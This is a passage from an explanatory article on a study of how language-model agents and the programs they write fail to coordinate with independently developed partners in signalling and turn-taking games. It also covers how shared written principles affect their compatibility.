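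Hayler and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them, but many still signalled. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code had an inherent advantage, but it turned the light on for a cat because acting seemed to go with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean "dog" and called that the natural convention.

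Some models had no usable code. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, playing Alice, nearly always turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two copies of this model averaged −0.75 points. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when playing Alice with an unspecified partner. After learning that its partner was a copy of itself, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. As in the study by Sinishaw and colleagues, knowing that its partner was a copy made the model confident in a convention it didn't have.

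The wording also changed the choices. GPT models removed the wall more often when the two signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". Translating the game into German changed some models' behaviour too. Alphabetical order is especially unreliable across languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

### Programs that clash

The agents described so far chose one action at a time. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that plays both roles, and they treat each program as the equivalent of one self-play training run. This setup is closer to self-play training because each program contains a complete joint strategy that can be tested with itself and with other programs.

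Five models each wrote six programs per game. The table shows the average scores, with one column for programs written independently by the same model and one for programs written by different models.

| Game | Safe choice | Program with itself | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Signalling over ten rounds | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
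| Card signalling | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow tunnel | none | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

In Cat & Dog, the programs nearly always worked with themselves and did worse than nothing with programs from other models. The averages hide two different patterns. Separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 with each other, and those by GPT-5.2 scored 9.54, so each model had a fairly consistent code. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 with each other, which means that the same model usually chose different codes on different attempts. (This figure comes from only three pairings.)

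A developer who tested only programs by Gemini 3 Pro would therefore see no drop in score between separate programs, and might conclude that the agents were safe with strangers. Paired with programs by other models, these programs averaged −1.63. The lopsided concert game can mislead a developer in the same way, but there joint training amplifies an early imbalance, whereas a language model's programs reflect tendencies the model already has. Repeating a training run with new seeds can reveal the variety of conventions that training produces, while sampling one language model many times may only produce the same convention again.

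The programs clashed partly because there are several obvious ways to order things, and these can produce opposite codes. One rule puts "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so the light is on for a cat. Another treats "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so the light is off for a cat.

Labels in the text can also prevent a clash. In the card game, Alice holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and Bob responds without seeing her card. B is safe and earns 8 points, while A and C can serve as signals that earn 10 if Bob understands them. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them used A to signal card 1 and C to signal card 2. A method that ignores names, such as Other-Play, would earn only 8.

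Labels become a problem when they favor a different option from the payoffs. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs. Both are sensible levers to coordinate on, just as Bach and Stravinsky are both defensible choices in the lopsided concert game.

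The tunnel game comes closest to the question of who should give way. Two agents must pass each other in a tunnel with a stretch wide enough for only one, and they lose a point for each step. The agents did very badly in 17% of games between programs from different models, compared with 7% when a program played itself. Because they share the reward, neither gains from going first, so the game lacks the conflict that two drivers in a hurry would have.

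### More reasoning

Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In Cat & Dog, copies of GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that, with more reasoning, the smaller models were more likely to conclude that a shared convention existed.

Some newer models improved with more effort. The table shows how often Alice removed the wall.

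| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two relatively small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat an ambiguous signal. Similarly, LOLA agents' more sophisticated reasoning about a partner did not make separate runs agree.

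### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a common text, called a coordination-friendly definition. Under their handwritten version, the agent must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It must check whether a different, equivalent signal would have worked just as well, and whether two similar players could have swapped roles. The text does not refer to any particular game or code, so developers could agree on it before they know what their agents will face.

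In Cat & Dog, this solved the problem for agents that choose one action at a time. Four models from different developers played in every combination of seats, and every pairing scored 5. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games did not achieve this. The programs' scores with programs from other models also rose, from −0.51 to 4.46, but their scores with themselves fell from 9.75 to 5.50. Like agents trained with Other-Play in the lever game, agents that follow the principles lose the benefits of a private code but become compatible with strangers.

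The effect was much less consistent elsewhere. In the card game, the score for programs from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, because the principles discouraged a signal that nearly all the programs could interpret. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast got stuck more often, each waiting for the other to go first, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

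In the ten-round signalling game, the principles also stopped agents from building a convention during play. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principles. With them, the copies chose the safe option in every round and averaged 50. Hayler and colleagues consider playing safe a better failure than confidently using incompatible codes, but it gives up nearly half of the available reward.

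A language model also searched automatically for a better text. The result was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten version, and its advice to agents was to choose actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by their partner. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten version did and brought modest gains for programs from different models. The search used only two games, so the text may not suit other games.

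The concert game would be a hard test for either version because it has no equivalent of removing the wall. "Always go to Bach" is an arbitrary convention, and "the Stravinsky fan gives way" depends on roles the players could swap. An agent that followed the handwritten text strictly would have to reject both. If it tossed a coin instead, it would average 1.25 with a similar agent, as Other-Play agents do. Either rejected convention would earn twice that.

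In a repeated game, a more specific text could tell agents to toss coins until they match and then take turns. That would work if every developer adopted it, but they would then have agreed on a convention for this kind of game rather than a general principle.
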